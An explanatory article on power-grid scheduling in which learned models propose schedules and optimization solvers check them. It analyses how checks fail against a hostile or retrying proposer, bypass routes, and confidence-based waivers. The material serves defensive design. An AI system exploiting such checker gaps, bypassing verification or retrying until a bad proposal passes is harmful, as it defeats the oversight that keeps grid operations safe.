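# Learned proposals checked by solvers in safety-critical systems: power grid scheduling and the general pattern

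## How a learned model proposes and a solver decides

A grid operator keeps electricity supply equal to demand across a region at every moment. A large enough imbalance can cause cascading blackouts. Many power stations need hours to start, so the operator must decide a day ahead which of them will run. It does this with an optimization solver, a program that searches for the cheapest schedule that satisfies a long list of technical rules. Over the past decade, researchers have added a model trained on earlier schedules. The model proposes all or part of a schedule, and the solver then checks, completes or rejects the proposal.

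The same division of labour could suit other settings where mistakes are dangerous and a learned system is fast but unreliable. Power scheduling is a convenient place to study it because engineers have already written the rules as equations and several groups have measured how well the combination works.

### The two scheduling problems

Unit commitment is the problem of deciding which generators run in each hour, at least cost, within technical limits. Every generator has a yes-or-no variable for every hour (on or off) and a continuous variable for its output in megawatts. Fritz, Makrides and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Fix*, write the problem compactly:

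minimise Σᵢ cᵢ(pᵢ, uᵢ)

subject to Σᵢ pᵢₜ = Lₜ for every hour t, and (pᵢ, uᵢ) ∈ Πᵢ for every generator i.

Here uᵢ is the on-off pattern of generator i, and pᵢ is its hourly output. The cost cᵢ covers fuel, starts, stops and staying online. Lₜ is the demand in hour t. The set Πᵢ contains the schedules that generator i can physically follow, given its minimum and maximum output, how fast it can ramp from one hour to the next, and how long it must stay on once started and off once stopped. Operators add reserve requirements and network limits.

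This kind of problem, with both yes-or-no and continuous variables, is called a mixed-integer program. The yes-or-no variables make it hard, because once they are all fixed, only a linear program remains, which computers can solve quickly. Several of the studies below use a benchmark from a 2025 Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) competition, with 51 thermal generators and a 72-hour horizon, which makes 3,672 on-off decisions. Real systems are far larger. *Day-ahead Market Clearing Software Performance Improvement* (Chen, Casto and colleagues, 2015) describes the market of the Midcontinent operator MISO, which covers 15 US states and Manitoba, as having 1,401 generating units and 45,098 network nodes.

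The second problem, optimal power flow, is to set generator outputs at the lowest cost while respecting the network's physics and limits. Operators cannot direct power down a chosen line because the flow on each line depends on generation and demand across the whole network. Relieving one overloaded line may therefore mean turning down a cheap plant and turning up an expensive one elsewhere. The full equations for alternating current are nonlinear and nonconvex, so a search can settle in a local minimum, a setting that no small adjustment improves even though a cheaper one exists. Scheduling software commonly uses a linear approximation instead. *GO Competition Challenge 3* (2024) describes the problem that combines the full physics with on-off decisions as vastly harder than the linear version.

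In practice, operators solve the two problems in stages. *Day Ahead Market Clearing Process* (2023) describes the stages at PJM, which runs the grid and wholesale market in a large part of the eastern United States. A mixed-integer program first commits units while modelling only the major transfer limits. A second application then computes outputs and prices with all constraints modelled, and a feasibility test follows.

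### Solving it again, on a deadline

All this has to fit a timetable. Under PJM's *Manual 11* (2025), bids for the next day close at 11:00, and PJM posts the schedules and prices, which are financially binding on participants, before 13:30. At 14:15 it starts a second commitment run with updated offers and forecasts, this time mainly for reliability, and it may do more runs before the operating day begins. In the real-time market, it optimizes and prices every five minutes.

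The two-and-a-half-hour window has to cover data preparation, repeated solves and review by staff. At MISO in 2015, a typical day-ahead run took 3 hours 40 minutes of a 4-hour window, and each mixed-integer solve had a limit of 1,200 seconds. Solving time also varies widely with the data. Chen and colleagues report that MISO's cases took about 100 seconds without transmission constraints, but a small share of real cases, those with many such constraints and many purely financial bids, reached the time limit without a satisfactory answer. PJM's *Performance Impact of Multi Schedule Model in MCE* (2022) reports that solves took about ten times as long when the software had to choose between price schedules for the same generator, as it may under emergency conditions, even though PJM had loosened the accuracy target a hundredfold.

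A learned model can help because the problem hardly changes from one solve to the next. In *Machine Learning for Expediting Security Constraint Unit Commitment Solution*, Xavier, Qiu and Ahmed (2019) counted one day-ahead solve a day, two reliability runs and another commitment run every hour, all with the same generators and lines and only slightly different demand and costs. MISO was saving two to three terabytes of such data a year. Yet no solve used what earlier ones had worked out. Human operators, by contrast, learn over the years which plants nearly always run and which lines nearly always matter.

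Researchers tried using neural networks to predict schedules in the 1990s, but Xavier and colleagues judge those attempts unsuccessful even on small, simplified cases. Their own method kept the solver and used past solutions to give it hints. It solved large test cases about 12 times faster than their benchmark algorithm, and they report no loss of quality. They used 300 synthetic cases for training and 30 for testing, made from public test networks with randomly drawn costs and loads. Argonne National Laboratory's *Artificial Intelligence for Improved Grid Operations and Planning* reports that an early version also did well in tests at MISO.

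### Proposer, checker and fallback

Three terms describe the parts of such a system. The proposer is the learned component; it suggests an answer or part of one, and nobody has to trust it. The checker is the procedure that accepts, completes or rejects a proposal, and the guarantee rests on it. The fallback is the trusted method that takes over when the checker has accepted no proposal. In grid scheduling one solver often does both of the trusted jobs, since it can test and improve a suggested schedule and can also solve the original problem with no suggestion at all. (A proposal may reach it as a starting point, as a set of decisions to hold fixed or as a list of limits to leave out, and the choice matters a good deal.)

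A model's schedule often can't be used directly, because a single wrong decision can break a constraint. *A Multi-Stage Warm-Start Deep Learning Framework for Unit Commitment* (Za'ter, Van Boven and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest numbers. Its network predicted about 98% of on-off decisions correctly on the EPRI benchmark, but only 31.6% of its schedules were feasible, meaning that they satisfied every constraint. Each schedule contains 3,672 decisions, so a 2% error rate means about 73 errors, and any one of them can stop a plant before its minimum running time is up. One schedule plotted in the paper was 98.7% correct and still broke the minimum on and off times. The 98% may overstate the network's accuracy, because Za'ter and colleagues made their training examples by perturbing the same competition cases on which they later tested it. Fixed repair rules made all 500 test schedules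 feasible.

Accuracy in the usual machine-learning sense is a poor guide to whether a schedule is usable, because it depends only on how many decisions are wrong, not on which ones.

### What the solver keeps track of

As it runs, a solver tracks the cost of the incumbent, which is the best feasible solution found so far, and a proven lower bound on the cost of any feasible solution. The optimality gap is the difference between the two, usually expressed as a percentage of the incumbent's cost.

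Bounds come from relaxation, which *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) describes as enlarging the set of feasible solutions. Dropping or loosening a rule keeps every schedule that was already allowed and may allow new ones. The cheapest schedule in the larger set therefore costs no more than the cheapest in the original set, so the optimal cost of the easy, relaxed problem is a lower bound on that of the hard one.

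Most solvers for mixed-integer programs build on this with branch and bound. The solver first lets each on-off variable take any value between 0 and 1, so that a generator may be 40% on. This relaxation is a linear program, and solving it gives a first lower bound on the cost. The solver then picks a variable with a fractional value and splits the problem into two branches, one with the generator off in that hour and one with it on. It solves the relaxation of each branch and keeps splitting. If a relaxation's solution sets every on-off variable to 0 or 1, or a quick heuristic turns it into a workable schedule, the solver has a feasible solution, which becomes the incumbent if it is cheaper than the last. The solver drops a branch if it contains no feasible solution or if its bound is already as high as the incumbent's cost. The bound for the whole problem is the lowest among the branches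 still open, and it rises as the solver works through them. The run ends when the bound equals the incumbent's cost, when the gap between them falls below a set tolerance, or when time runs out.

Xavier and colleagues gave the industry standard in 2019 as a gap of 0.1% within 30 minutes, and noted that operators often had to stop earlier with a larger gap. They estimated that halving the allowed gap could save $200 million a year in a $400 billion market. That estimate is better read as an upper limit, because it treats the whole gap as waste. The best schedule found so far can already be the cheapest one, even if the solver has not yet proved it.

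### Two generators and 100 megawatts

This example includes all of these quantities and is small enough to work by hand. Demand for one hour is 100 MW. Unit A can supply up to 80 MW at $20 per megawatt-hour, and unit B up to 60 MW at $30. Both are running, so the only decision is how to divide the load between them. A trained model proposes 60 MW from A and 40 MW from B.

The feasibility check is three comparisons: 60 + 40 = 100, 60 is at most 80, and 40 is at most 60. The proposal passes and costs 20 × 60 + 30 × 40 = $2,400.

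Is that cheap? Write a and b for the two outputs. Since a + b must equal 100, the cost of any dispatch whatever is

20a + 30b = 30(a + b) − 10a = 3,000 − 10a.

A can give no more than 80 MW, so the cost is at least 3,000 − 10 × 80 = $2,200. This proves the bound without a search for a better dispatch. The proof uses the dual prices of two constraints, $30 for the demand and $10 for A's capacity. In economic terms, with A at full output, one more megawatt of demand would have to come from B at $30, and one more megawatt of capacity at A would replace B's output and save $10. The locational marginal prices that PJM publishes for points on its network are dual prices of the same kind.

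The gap is $2,400 − $2,200 = $200, or 8.3% of the proposal's cost. If the operator's tolerance is 0.1%, the proposal can serve as an incumbent, but the solver has to continue. It finds a dispatch of 80 MW from A and 20 MW from B, which costs 20 × 80 + 30 × 20 = $2,200. This equals the lower bound, so no cheaper dispatch exists.

The dual prices need not come from a trustworthy source either. Suppose someone guesses $25 for demand and $5 for A's capacity. The cost 20a + 30b is at least 25(a + b) − 5a, because b cannot be negative, and this is at least 2,500 − 400 = $2,100. This bound is weaker but still valid. Any prices give a valid bound as long as, for each unit, the demand price minus any capacity price is at most the unit's cost. Here 25 − 5 ≤ 20 for A and 25 ≤ 30 for B, which a checker can confirm with a little arithmetic.

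The three comparisons show whether the dispatch is feasible, and the bound shows whether it is near the cheapest. Neither test shows whether the model, meaning the equations and data the checker uses, is right. Suppose a fault has cut unit A's maximum output to 70 MW, but the data still list 80 MW. The solver's dispatch passes both tests with a gap of zero, but A cannot produce the scheduled output. The learned proposal, which set A at only 60 MW, would have worked. The calculation could not have revealed the error because every step used the 80 MW figure.

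The published experiments are set up in a way that leaves out much of the third question. Za'ter and colleagues assume perfect forecasts of demand, wind and sun. Like Fritz and colleagues, they also model the grid without a network, as if all generators and customers sat at one point. In these papers, a "feasible" schedule means one that is feasible in that simplified system.

### Why checking can be cheaper than finding

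The example is an instance of a general idea in computer science. McConnell and colleagues argue that a program should deliver, along with each answer, a certificate: extra output that lets a simple program confirm the answer without trusting whatever produced it. For linear programs the dual prices do this, and the paper calls checking them trivial. The hard theorem, that prices matching the optimum always exist, matters to whoever must find them; the checker can do without it. (Solvers compute with rounded numbers, so the match is rarely exact in practice.)

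Testing whether a complete schedule is feasible is just as easy at full size. The checker goes through the constraints one at a time, so the work grows with the number of constraints, however the schedule was produced. If the proposal gives only the on-off pattern, the checker has to solve a linear program for the outputs, which is still a small job. *Reinforcement learning on the EPRI AI-ccelerating Unit Commitment benchmark* (Pramita and O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that a trained policy produced a 72-hour schedule in about 0.07 seconds, or 0.12 seconds with the outputs included, while a conventional solve took a median of 52 seconds.

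The solver's task is harder when the proposal settles only some of the on-off decisions. It must then solve a smaller mixed-integer problem to find values for the rest or show that none exist. The method of Fritz and colleagues, which won the EPRI competition, fixes the decisions that a classifier predicts with high confidence and leaves the others to the solver. It was on average 20.8 times faster than the full solve, with a mean gap of 0.48%. It gave a feasible schedule in 99.81% of test cases, and the remaining 0.19% need a fallback.

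Proving that a feasible schedule is close to the cheapest can be harder than the two-unit example suggests. If unit B must produce at least 30 MW whenever it runs, the cheapest dispatch becomes 70 MW from A and 30 MW from B, at $2,300. But the relaxation allows B to be half on, with limits of 15 and 30 MW, so it still permits 80 MW from A and 20 MW from B, at $2,200. Even if the trained model proposes the best schedule immediately, a gap of 4.3% remains between its cost and the solver's lower bound. To close the gap, the solver has to branch, considering B off and B on separately. With B off, A cannot meet the demand alone, and with B on, the bound rises to $2,300. Two branches are enough here, but with thousands of on-off variables the number can become enormous, and no known method gives a short proof of optimality for every such problem.

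Pramita and O'Sullivan gave an open-source solver, HiGHS, a learned schedule as its starting point and left the problem otherwise unchanged. The solves became only 1.1 to 1.2 times faster because, in their words, "solve time is dominated by closing the bound". A better starting schedule lets the solver discard some branches sooner, but it does not raise the bound in those that remain. MISO's engineers had said in 2015 that a better initial solution might not make the solver any faster.

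The learned schedule did improve the best schedule HiGHS had found by the deadline. Without a starting point, HiGHS reached its 100-second limit on 42% of the cases, and its schedules cost on average 2.4% more than the best known ones. With the learned schedule, the excess fell to 0.07%. It is unclear how much of this improvement is due to learning, because a simple rule that switches on the cheapest plants until capacity reaches 110% of demand reduced the excess to 0.10%. These solves ran on a single processor thread, and a commercial solver on an operator's hardware would presumably gain less from either starting schedule.

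With the full alternating-current equations, a solver may not even give a bound on how much cheaper another solution could be. It can stop at a local minimum and return settings that satisfy every equation. Anyone can verify this by substitution, but the check doesn't show whether a cheaper solution exists. A bound requires solving a separate relaxation, which may be loose.

The time available limits how strict a check the designer can require. Checking that a schedule is feasible takes a fraction of a second, but proving that its cost is within 0.1% of the minimum can take nearly as long as solving the problem without a proposer.

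## The conditions under which safety does not depend on the learned model

A designer has to be able to say what the check guarantees, and test results are not enough for that. When Fritz and colleagues report feasible schedules in 99.81% of test cases, the figure describes one classifier on one set of cases. It may change as soon as somebody retrains the classifier. A stronger claim covers all proposers at once:

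*For every possible proposer, including a hostile one, the action that the equipment carries out has property P.*

The safety property P might be "no line carries more than its limit". If safety does not depend on the learned model, engineers can replace the model with a better one, or with a random number generator, and P still holds. A bad proposer then wastes time and money, because the checker rejects more of its output and the system uses the fallback more often.

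Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, work out when safety does not depend on the learned model. They consider a controller that acts repeatedly on a physical system, and they assume a worst-case proposer. Before choosing an action, the proposer has access to the true state of the system, which the checker can only estimate, as well as every random error so far and the full set of actions the checker would accept. No real model has this much information, but a guarantee that holds against such a proposer also holds under retries, drifting data, a botched update or sabotage.

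### What has to hold

The proposer must have no route to the equipment except through the check. Under this requirement, which Wan and colleagues call the no-bypass condition, the equipment carries out a proposal if it lies in the accepted set, and otherwise the fallback takes over. If the proposer can write directly to the equipment with probability p, the chance of an unsafe action is at least p times the rate at which it picks unsafe actions. That rate can be high even when the proposer is not adversarial. For example, 467 of the 525 complete schedules that Fritz and colleagues took directly from their classifier were infeasible.

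On a grid, the route ends in the targets that the operator sends to power stations. The tariff of the New York operator, NYISO, refers to targets set every five minutes and lets generators without the communications or control hardware to respond to them bid in a separate, fixed mode. The no-bypass condition requires every such target to come from the checked calculation.

A bypass can be less obvious than a stray network connection. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) compares systems built around language models, many of which call a power-flow program or a solver. It finds that most of them rely on the solver's results without making verification a distinct step. If the language model then writes up the result for an operator, it does so after the check, so nothing catches a figure it gets wrong. An engineer who types in a model's suggestion by hand also bypasses the check.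 A designer creates another bypass by letting the proposer supply the line limits or the demand forecast, because the proposer's output then changes what counts as acceptable.

Computer security has long called a gate of this kind a reference monitor. The control catalogue of NIST, the US standards agency, specifies one that is "tamperproof, always invoked, and small enough" to analyse and test completely. According to CSF Tools' *AC-25*, this control is in none of the catalogue's baselines, including the three for operational technology (the computers that run industrial equipment). A utility can therefore follow the baseline in full and still lack a gate that every command must pass, so the designer has to specify it explicitly. A commercial optimization solver would probably be too large to meet the size requirement, but a separate program that only compares a finished schedule with its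 limits could meet it.

Next, every action that the checker would accept at a given moment must be safe, whether or not anyone proposes it. Wan and colleagues call this setwise soundness. In the two-generator example, it failed because the outdated 80 MW figure for unit A meant the checker would accept a dispatch that A could not deliver. The learned proposal would have worked, but another proposer could have asked A for 80 MW.

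Finally, the fallback must be safe whenever it may have to take over. Wan and colleagues include part of this requirement in their definition of a viable action, which must keep P true and leave the fallback able to work afterwards. Suppose a power station has to stay off for eight hours once it stops. Stopping it at noon may satisfy every limit at noon but leave too little capacity for the evening peak, whichever method is scheduling by then. A day-ahead solve includes constraints for the evening hours, but a dispatch program that covers only the next five minutes does not. Planning has one advantage over control, which is that the fallback starts from the same position as the proposer did, though with less time, because a rejected schedule has not been carried out.

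### The theorem and its proof

At each step t, let Aₜ be the set of actions that the checker would accept, and let V(xₜ) be the set of viable actions when the true state of the system is xₜ. Write Bₜ for setwise failure, the event that Aₜ contains at least one action outside V(xₜ). Part (a) of the theorem concerns a single step and needs only the no-bypass condition and some technical regularity:

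largest value, over all proposers, of Pr(the equipment carries out a proposal outside V(xₜ)) = Pr(Bₜ).

Both probabilities are conditional on the information that the checker has. Without a bypass, any proposal that the equipment carries out lies in Aₜ. If that proposal is not viable, then Aₜ contains a non-viable action, which is the event Bₜ. So for any proposer, the probability that the equipment carries out a non-viable action is at most Pr(Bₜ). A proposer with access to both xₜ and Aₜ can reach this bound by picking a non-viable member of Aₜ whenever there is one.

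Part (b) covers a whole run of T steps and adds the fallback. For every proposer,

Pr(P fails at some step) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T + η.

Here αₜ is an upper limit on the probability of setwise failure at step t, whatever has happened before. The last term, η, is the design-time risk, meaning the probability that the engineers' argument about the fallback and about what makes an action viable does not hold.

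To prove the bound, suppose that no setwise failure occurs at any step and that the design-time argument holds. Then at each step the equipment carries out either a viable proposal or the fallback, and the fallback starts from a situation its designers planned for, so P holds throughout. P can therefore fail only if at least one of T + 1 events occurs: a setwise failure at one of the T steps, or a failure of the design-time argument. The probability of that is at most the sum of the events' probabilities. The proof assumes nothing about how the proposer behaves, so replacing the proposer halfway through leaves the bound unchanged.

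PJM does a real-time run every five minutes, or 105,120 runs a year. If each run had a one-in-a-million risk of setwise failure, summing over the runs would give a yearly bound of about 10.5% plus η. To keep the checker's share at 0.1% a year, the risk per run would have to be about one in 100 million. Showing by testing that the risk is that low, at 95% confidence, would take about 300 million independent trials with no failures. η is even harder to estimate because it includes mistakes that the engineers have not thought of.

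Wan and colleagues distinguish the two parts by strength. In part (a), setwise soundness at a given level of risk is both necessary and sufficient to keep every proposer's risk of getting a non-viable proposal executed within that level. In part (b), setwise soundness together with the design-time argument is sufficient for safety but not necessary. A system without setwise soundness may still be safe, because an action counts as non-viable when it merely lacks a proof of safety. For example, a line that carries 1% more than its rating on a cold day will probably be fine. An auditor who finds a non-viable action in the accepted set has therefore refuted the claim about every proposer, but has not shown that an accident will follow.

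### How retries inflate a small error

Many designs test each proposal statistically, with a learned critic, a set of random simulations or a noisy measurement. The engineer calibrates the test so that it passes 5% of bad candidates. This is an error rate per bad candidate, and the risk for the whole system can differ from it.

Wan and colleagues give a counterexample, restated here for a power grid. A model proposes ten ways to redispatch a group of generators, each of which would overload a different line. The checker tests each proposal with one noisy reading from that line and rejects it with probability 0.95. If the errors in the readings are independent, the checker rejects all ten with probability 0.95¹⁰ = 0.60, so at least one bad proposal passes with probability 0.40. With 50 proposals, that probability rises to 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 0.92. A system that keeps proposing until something passes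 will carry out the bad proposal that passed. This can happen without anyone intending harm, because people normally run such models by retrying after a rejection.

The risk is higher than under independence, and at its highest, when the errors never coincide, so that each bad candidate passes its test on a different occasion. The probabilities then add up to 50% for ten candidates and 100% for 20. If all ten tests use the same reading, they pass or fail together and the risk stays at 5%. A designer who does not know how the errors are related has to assume the sum of the probabilities.

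One repair is to divide the error budget and test each of ten candidates at 0.5%, which keeps the total error probability to at most 5% however the tests depend on one another. *ProxyGuard* (2026), a paper on checking randomized methods of releasing data, tested a similar correction, Holm's method, in 5,000 trials with 20 candidates. The correction reduced the share of trials in which at least one invalid candidate was approved from 44.0% with separate tests to 1.94%. But against a hostile proposer, the budget has to cover every candidate it *could* submit, because a proposer that can predict which bad candidate will pass needs only one attempt. Generator outputs vary continuously, so there are infinitely many possible candidates. Dividing the budget equally among them would leave nothing for each, so the check has to be sound for the whole set at once.

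Repeating the test on the same candidate has the opposite effect from trying new ones. Three independent runs with a majority vote reduce a 5% error to 0.7%. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, proves a general version: if each run is right at least two-thirds of the time, the error of the majority falls exponentially with the number of runs, and the set of things the checker accepts does not change. Accepting a candidate if any one of three runs passes it, rather than a majority, would raise the error to 14%. The runs must also be independent, because a majority vote cannot correct an error they all share, such as a sensor that always reads 5% low.

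Experiments with language models have found a related problem. *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) sorted mathematics problems by how many attempts a model needed before an automatic checker passed an answer. Human experts re-marked a sample of the passed answers and found 28% wrong where the model had needed two attempts, 35% where it had needed three or four, and 49% where it had needed five to eight. This can happen even if the checker gets no worse, because the model produces fewer right answers on hard problems, so wrong ones make up more of what passes. Two language models that re-marked the same answers put the last figure at only 24.4% and 12.6%, which is a reason not to calibrate one learned checker with another. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) had already found a similar pattern in computer code checked by imperfect tests, where further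 attempts soon do more harm than good once a wrong pass is penalized.

A checker's measured error rate also depends on which proposer made the mistakes it was tested on. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) points out that a checker can be excellent at catching random mistakes and still miss those that its own proposer tends to make. The paper sensibly recommends measuring the checker on that proposer's mistakes. But the result is little guide to how the checker will perform with the next proposer, and the claim that safety does not depend on the learned model was supposed to cover every proposer.

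A deterministic check avoids the problem. Adding up the outputs and comparing each with its limit gives the same verdict every time, so a bad schedule has no better chance on the millionth attempt than on the first. Wan and colleagues have the checker work with a range of states that the system might be in and accept only actions that are viable in all of them. If a deterministic calculation enforces this, the bound for the whole run shrinks to

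Pr(P fails at some step) ≤ Γ + η,

where Γ is the probability that the true state ever falls outside the range. All the statistical risk now lies in the estimate of the state, and retries cannot multiply it, provided that the estimate stays valid whatever actions the proposer chooses. (They also prove that a checker cannot be both reliable and permissive when its measurements fail to distinguish a safe state from an unsafe one.)

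A checker that always gives the same verdict on the same schedule can still be unsafe, though. A neural network with fixed weights is deterministic, but if it wrongly accepts a bad schedule, it will do so every time, and a proposer that searches for long enough may find that schedule. A check that compares a schedule with its limits is safe to repeat because anyone can prove which schedules it accepts.

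### Using the proposal without trusting it

The checker may use what the proposer supplies, as long as the accepted set stays sound no matter what the proposer supplies. Wan and colleagues give intersection as an example of a harmless use, where the checker accepts only actions that are both in a certified set and on the proposer's list. The list can only remove actions from the certified set.

Fixing some on-off decisions before the solver starts has the same structure. In *Structure-Aware Commitment Reduction for Network-Constrained Unit Commitment with Solver-Preserving Guarantees*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-4o choose about 10% of the decisions to fix on a 73-bus test network. The solver decided the rest under all the original constraints. Fixing decisions can only remove schedules from the feasible set, so any schedule the solver returns is feasible in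 the original problem. If no feasible schedule remains, the solver returns nothing and the system uses the fallback.

Wang and colleagues also fixed about 10% of the decisions at random, in effect testing a very bad proposer. The constraints still held, but the cost rose by 6.1% and the solve took 3,005 seconds, compared with 1,149 for the unassisted solver. With GPT-4o's choices, the solve took 178 seconds and the cost rose by less than 0.3%.

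Waiving the check when the model reports high confidence is harmful. A hostile proposer can report full confidence every time and avoid the check entirely. Ordinary models are a problem too. *Energy-based Epistemic Uncertainty for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) found that some graph neural networks, which process data arranged as nodes and links, become more confident as their inputs move further from the training data. On a grid, the waiver would then apply most often on days unlike any in the records, when the check matters most.

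Fritz and colleagues suggest that confidence thresholds like those they use for fixing decisions could also determine which constraints to delete from the solver's problem. Deleting a constraint waives the solver's check on it, which is easy to miss. Fixing a decision shrinks the set of schedules that the solver can return, but deleting a constraint may enlarge it. After a wrong deletion, the solver can return a schedule that overloads a line and report it as feasible. *Cost-driven Screening of Network Constraints for the Unit Commitment Problem* (2021) describes this risk for any screening method that relies on machine learning alone.

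There are two ways to delete constraints safely. The first is to prove that a limit is redundant. *Vertex-Guided Redundant Constraints Identification for Unit Commitment* (2025) describes the standard calculation, which finds the largest flow that a line could carry under any schedule in a relaxed version of the problem. If that flow is within the limit, the limit is redundant. The second is to check the solver's schedule against the limits that were left out. In *Learning to Solve Large-Scale Security-Constrained Unit Commitment Problems* (2019), a model chooses which transmission limits the solver enforces at first. The solver then adds any limits that its schedule violates and solves again, until it finds no more violations. A wrong choice by the model leads to extra rounds of solving.

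*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a framework for judging the advice that language models give to industrial plants, applies the same rule to permissions. A model's authority may narrow during an incident, for example because sensor data have become unreliable, but it cannot widen on the basis of model output that calls a broader action necessary. Good scores on other criteria also cannot make up for a failed safety check.

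A proposal can affect a solver's result even when it leaves the problem unchanged. In the user forum post *MIP start causes gurobi to fail*, Oscar (2017) described a model that the commercial solver Gurobi reported as "infeasible or unbounded" after receiving a starting solution. Zonghao Gu of Gurobi replied that the solver had used the starting solution to tighten the limits on variables, which left the first relaxation slightly infeasible. This error was on the safe side because it leads to the fallback rather than a bad schedule, but it shows that a solver given a proposal is not fully independent of the proposer. It is cleaner to have a separate program, which never receives the proposal, check the finished schedule against the original constraints.

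### Which property a grid solver protects

Suppose every schedule, including the fallback's, must pass such a comparison before it reaches the generators. The claim about every proposer then holds for one particular P: *the schedule satisfies every constraint in the checker's model*. Those constraints cover the balance of supply and demand, the generators' technical limits and, if the model includes the network, the calculated line flows. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (Gopinath, 2026) states that a formal certificate establishes "only the properties actually expressed" in its specification.

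This P can be weaker than it sounds. Fritz and colleagues' model lets demand go unserved at a high penalty cost. In one test, they fixed every decision to which the classifier gave a probability above 90% or below 10%, and every case produced a feasible schedule. The worst schedule had an optimality gap of 96%, meaning it cost about 25 times the lower bound. The most likely explanation is that it left customers without power and incurred the penalty. To make P rule this out, an operator has to add a limit on unserved demand to the constraints.

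This P does not cover cost. When decisions were fixed at random, every constraint held but the cost rose by 6.1%. A cost guarantee that holds for every proposer needs a lower bound for the original problem, because after decisions are fixed the solver proves optimality only among the remaining schedules. P does not cover prices or fairness either. Two schedules can pass the same comparison but run different companies' power stations, and the choice between them may depend on the proposer.

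Usefulness needs a separate requirement. A checker that rejects every proposal is sound, because it never accepts an unsafe action, but it leaves the system always using the fallback. Gopinath makes the general point that a system can satisfy a limit on what it may do by refusing every useful task, and therefore asks for a second list, of what the system must be able to do. For a grid operator, that could be a minimum share of days on which a proposal passes and saves time. Unlike P, this share depends on the proposer, so engineers have to measure it again each time they change the model.

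## Choosing how the proposal enters the solver

A proposal can reach the solver as a starting schedule, as hints about where to search, as a shortened list of constraints, as a set of decisions already made, or as a finished schedule. Each option leaves the solver less to do than the one before. The choice also changes what the solver's final report means. A report of "cost $3,000, gap zero" means that, for the problem the solver received, the schedule is feasible and no feasible schedule costs less. That problem may differ from the operator's.

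Let F be the set of schedules that satisfy all the operator's constraints, and z\* the cost of the cheapest one. Fixing decisions gives the solver a subset of F, while leaving out constraints gives it a larger set that contains F. Therefore

cheapest cost after leaving out constraints ≤ z\* ≤ cheapest cost after fixing decisions.

The solver's lower bound therefore still holds for the original problem if constraints are missing, but it may be too high if decisions are fixed. Similarly, if no schedule is feasible even with some constraints missing, the original problem is infeasible too, but badly fixed decisions can make even an easy problem infeasible.

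A small example shows how the same mistake affects several of these options. Demand for one hour is 100 MW. Unit A can supply up to 100 MW at $20 per megawatt-hour, plus $500 to start. Unit B can also supply up to 100 MW, at $30 per megawatt-hour with no start-up cost. Running A alone costs $2,500, the minimum, and running B alone costs $3,000. The trained model wrongly predicts that A should stay off.

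### A starting schedule

As a warm start, the prediction does little harm. The solver takes "B alone" as its incumbent at $3,000 and searches the unchanged problem until it finds "A alone" at $2,500. The zero gap it finally reports holds for the original problem.

According to Gurobi's *Warm Start Options*, the solver accepts a feasible start immediately, tries to repair an infeasible one and discards it if the repair fails. A start can give values for only some of the variables, and the solver then tries to fill in the rest. Starts that are far from feasible can slow the solver down. A log message that a start produced no new incumbent doesn't necessarily mean the proposal was poor, because the solver's own heuristics may already have found an equally good schedule. An engineer who counts every such message as a failure of the proposer will therefore count too many failures.

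A proposal that sets only some of the decisions can work better than a complete one. In *Learning to Solve Large-Scale Security-Constrained Unit Commitment Problems*, Xavier, Qiu and Ahmed used the 50 most similar past cases to build starting points for the solver, on test networks with up to 1,388 generators. The solver could not repair any of the schedules in which they set every on-off decision by majority vote. When they set only the decisions on which more than 90% of the past cases agreed, the solver completed the schedule in every test, at the same cost as the best schedule it eventually found. The average solve time fell from 80 to 53 seconds, and a perfect prediction would have reduced it to 46.

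That is a speed-up of about 1.5, compared with the 1.1 to 1.2 that Pramita and O'Sullivan measured. The results probably differ because different parts of the solver's job were slow. Xavier and colleagues observed that their solver found a strong lower bound fairly quickly and, in hard cases, spent much of its time looking for a schedule close to that bound. In Pramita and O'Sullivan's cases, the solver spent most of its time raising the bound. An engineer can check the solver's log to see which situation applies before training a model.

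(A warm start can still affect which of several almost equally cheap schedules the solver returns, and so which companies receive payments.)

### Hints about where to search

A proposal can also guide the solver throughout the search. In Gurobi, a user can give a variable a likely value and a level of confidence, and the solver uses these hints in its heuristics and when choosing branches. The user can control branching more directly with *BranchPriority*, a number for each variable that determines which fractional variable the solver branches on first.

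Suppose A and B belong to a larger problem in which the solver must branch on A. The hint that A is off may lead the solver to explore the "A off" branch first, where it finds the $3,000 schedule. But every split creates both branches, and the solver cannot discard the "A on" branch while that branch's bound is $2,500 and the incumbent costs $3,000. Both claims in the solver's final report remain true of the original problem, whatever the search order.

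Bad advice can still waste time, so the solver may be less far into its search at the deadline. It will then have a worse schedule and a wider gap, though it will report the gap correctly. In its documentation, the solver vendor Gurobi expects low-quality hints to waste some effort without slowing the solver dramatically, but none of the three papers on the EPRI benchmark tests this.

Gurobi's *What are the differences between MIP Starts and Variable Hints* states that neither feature can fix a variable. To do that, the user has to change the variable's lower and upper bounds. An auditor can therefore compare the bounds in the solver's input with those in the operator's data. If they differ, the system is fixing decisions, whatever its designers call it. Za'ter and colleagues, for example, describe fixing confident predictions under the heading of warm starts.

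### Leaving limits out and putting them back

Operators require the grid to stay within its limits even after the loss of any one line, so the solver needs a limit for every line under every possible outage. The number of limits grows with the square of the number of lines and can exceed a hundred million for a system with 10,000 lines. Very few of them matter, and in Xavier and colleagues' tests the conventional method had to add an average of only about 11 per hour of the schedule. Operators already choose in advance which limits to include, partly from experience, so a trained model would replace a judgement that people now make.

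Suppose that A's power must travel down a line with a 70 MW limit, and the model predicts that this limit will not matter. Without the limit, the solver returns a schedule that runs only A, at $2,500, with a zero gap. The lower bound is correct, since no schedule can cost less, but this schedule puts 100 MW on the 70 MW line.

*Large-scale Grid Optimization* (2025), a review of the field, notes that testing the schedule against the omitted limits catches the mistake quickly. Here the check finds a 30 MW overload and restores the limit. The second solve gives 70 MW from A and 30 MW from B, at a cost of $500 + $1,400 + $900 = $2,800, which is the true minimum given this line's limit.

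When the schedule violates no omitted limit, it is feasible in the original problem. The lower bound was valid even while limits were omitted, so the full guarantee holds again. The loop must end because each round restores at least one limit from a finite list. In Xavier and colleagues' version, the program computes the flows for every outage after each solve. It keeps only the worst violation for each line and hour, and restores at most 15 of these per hour.

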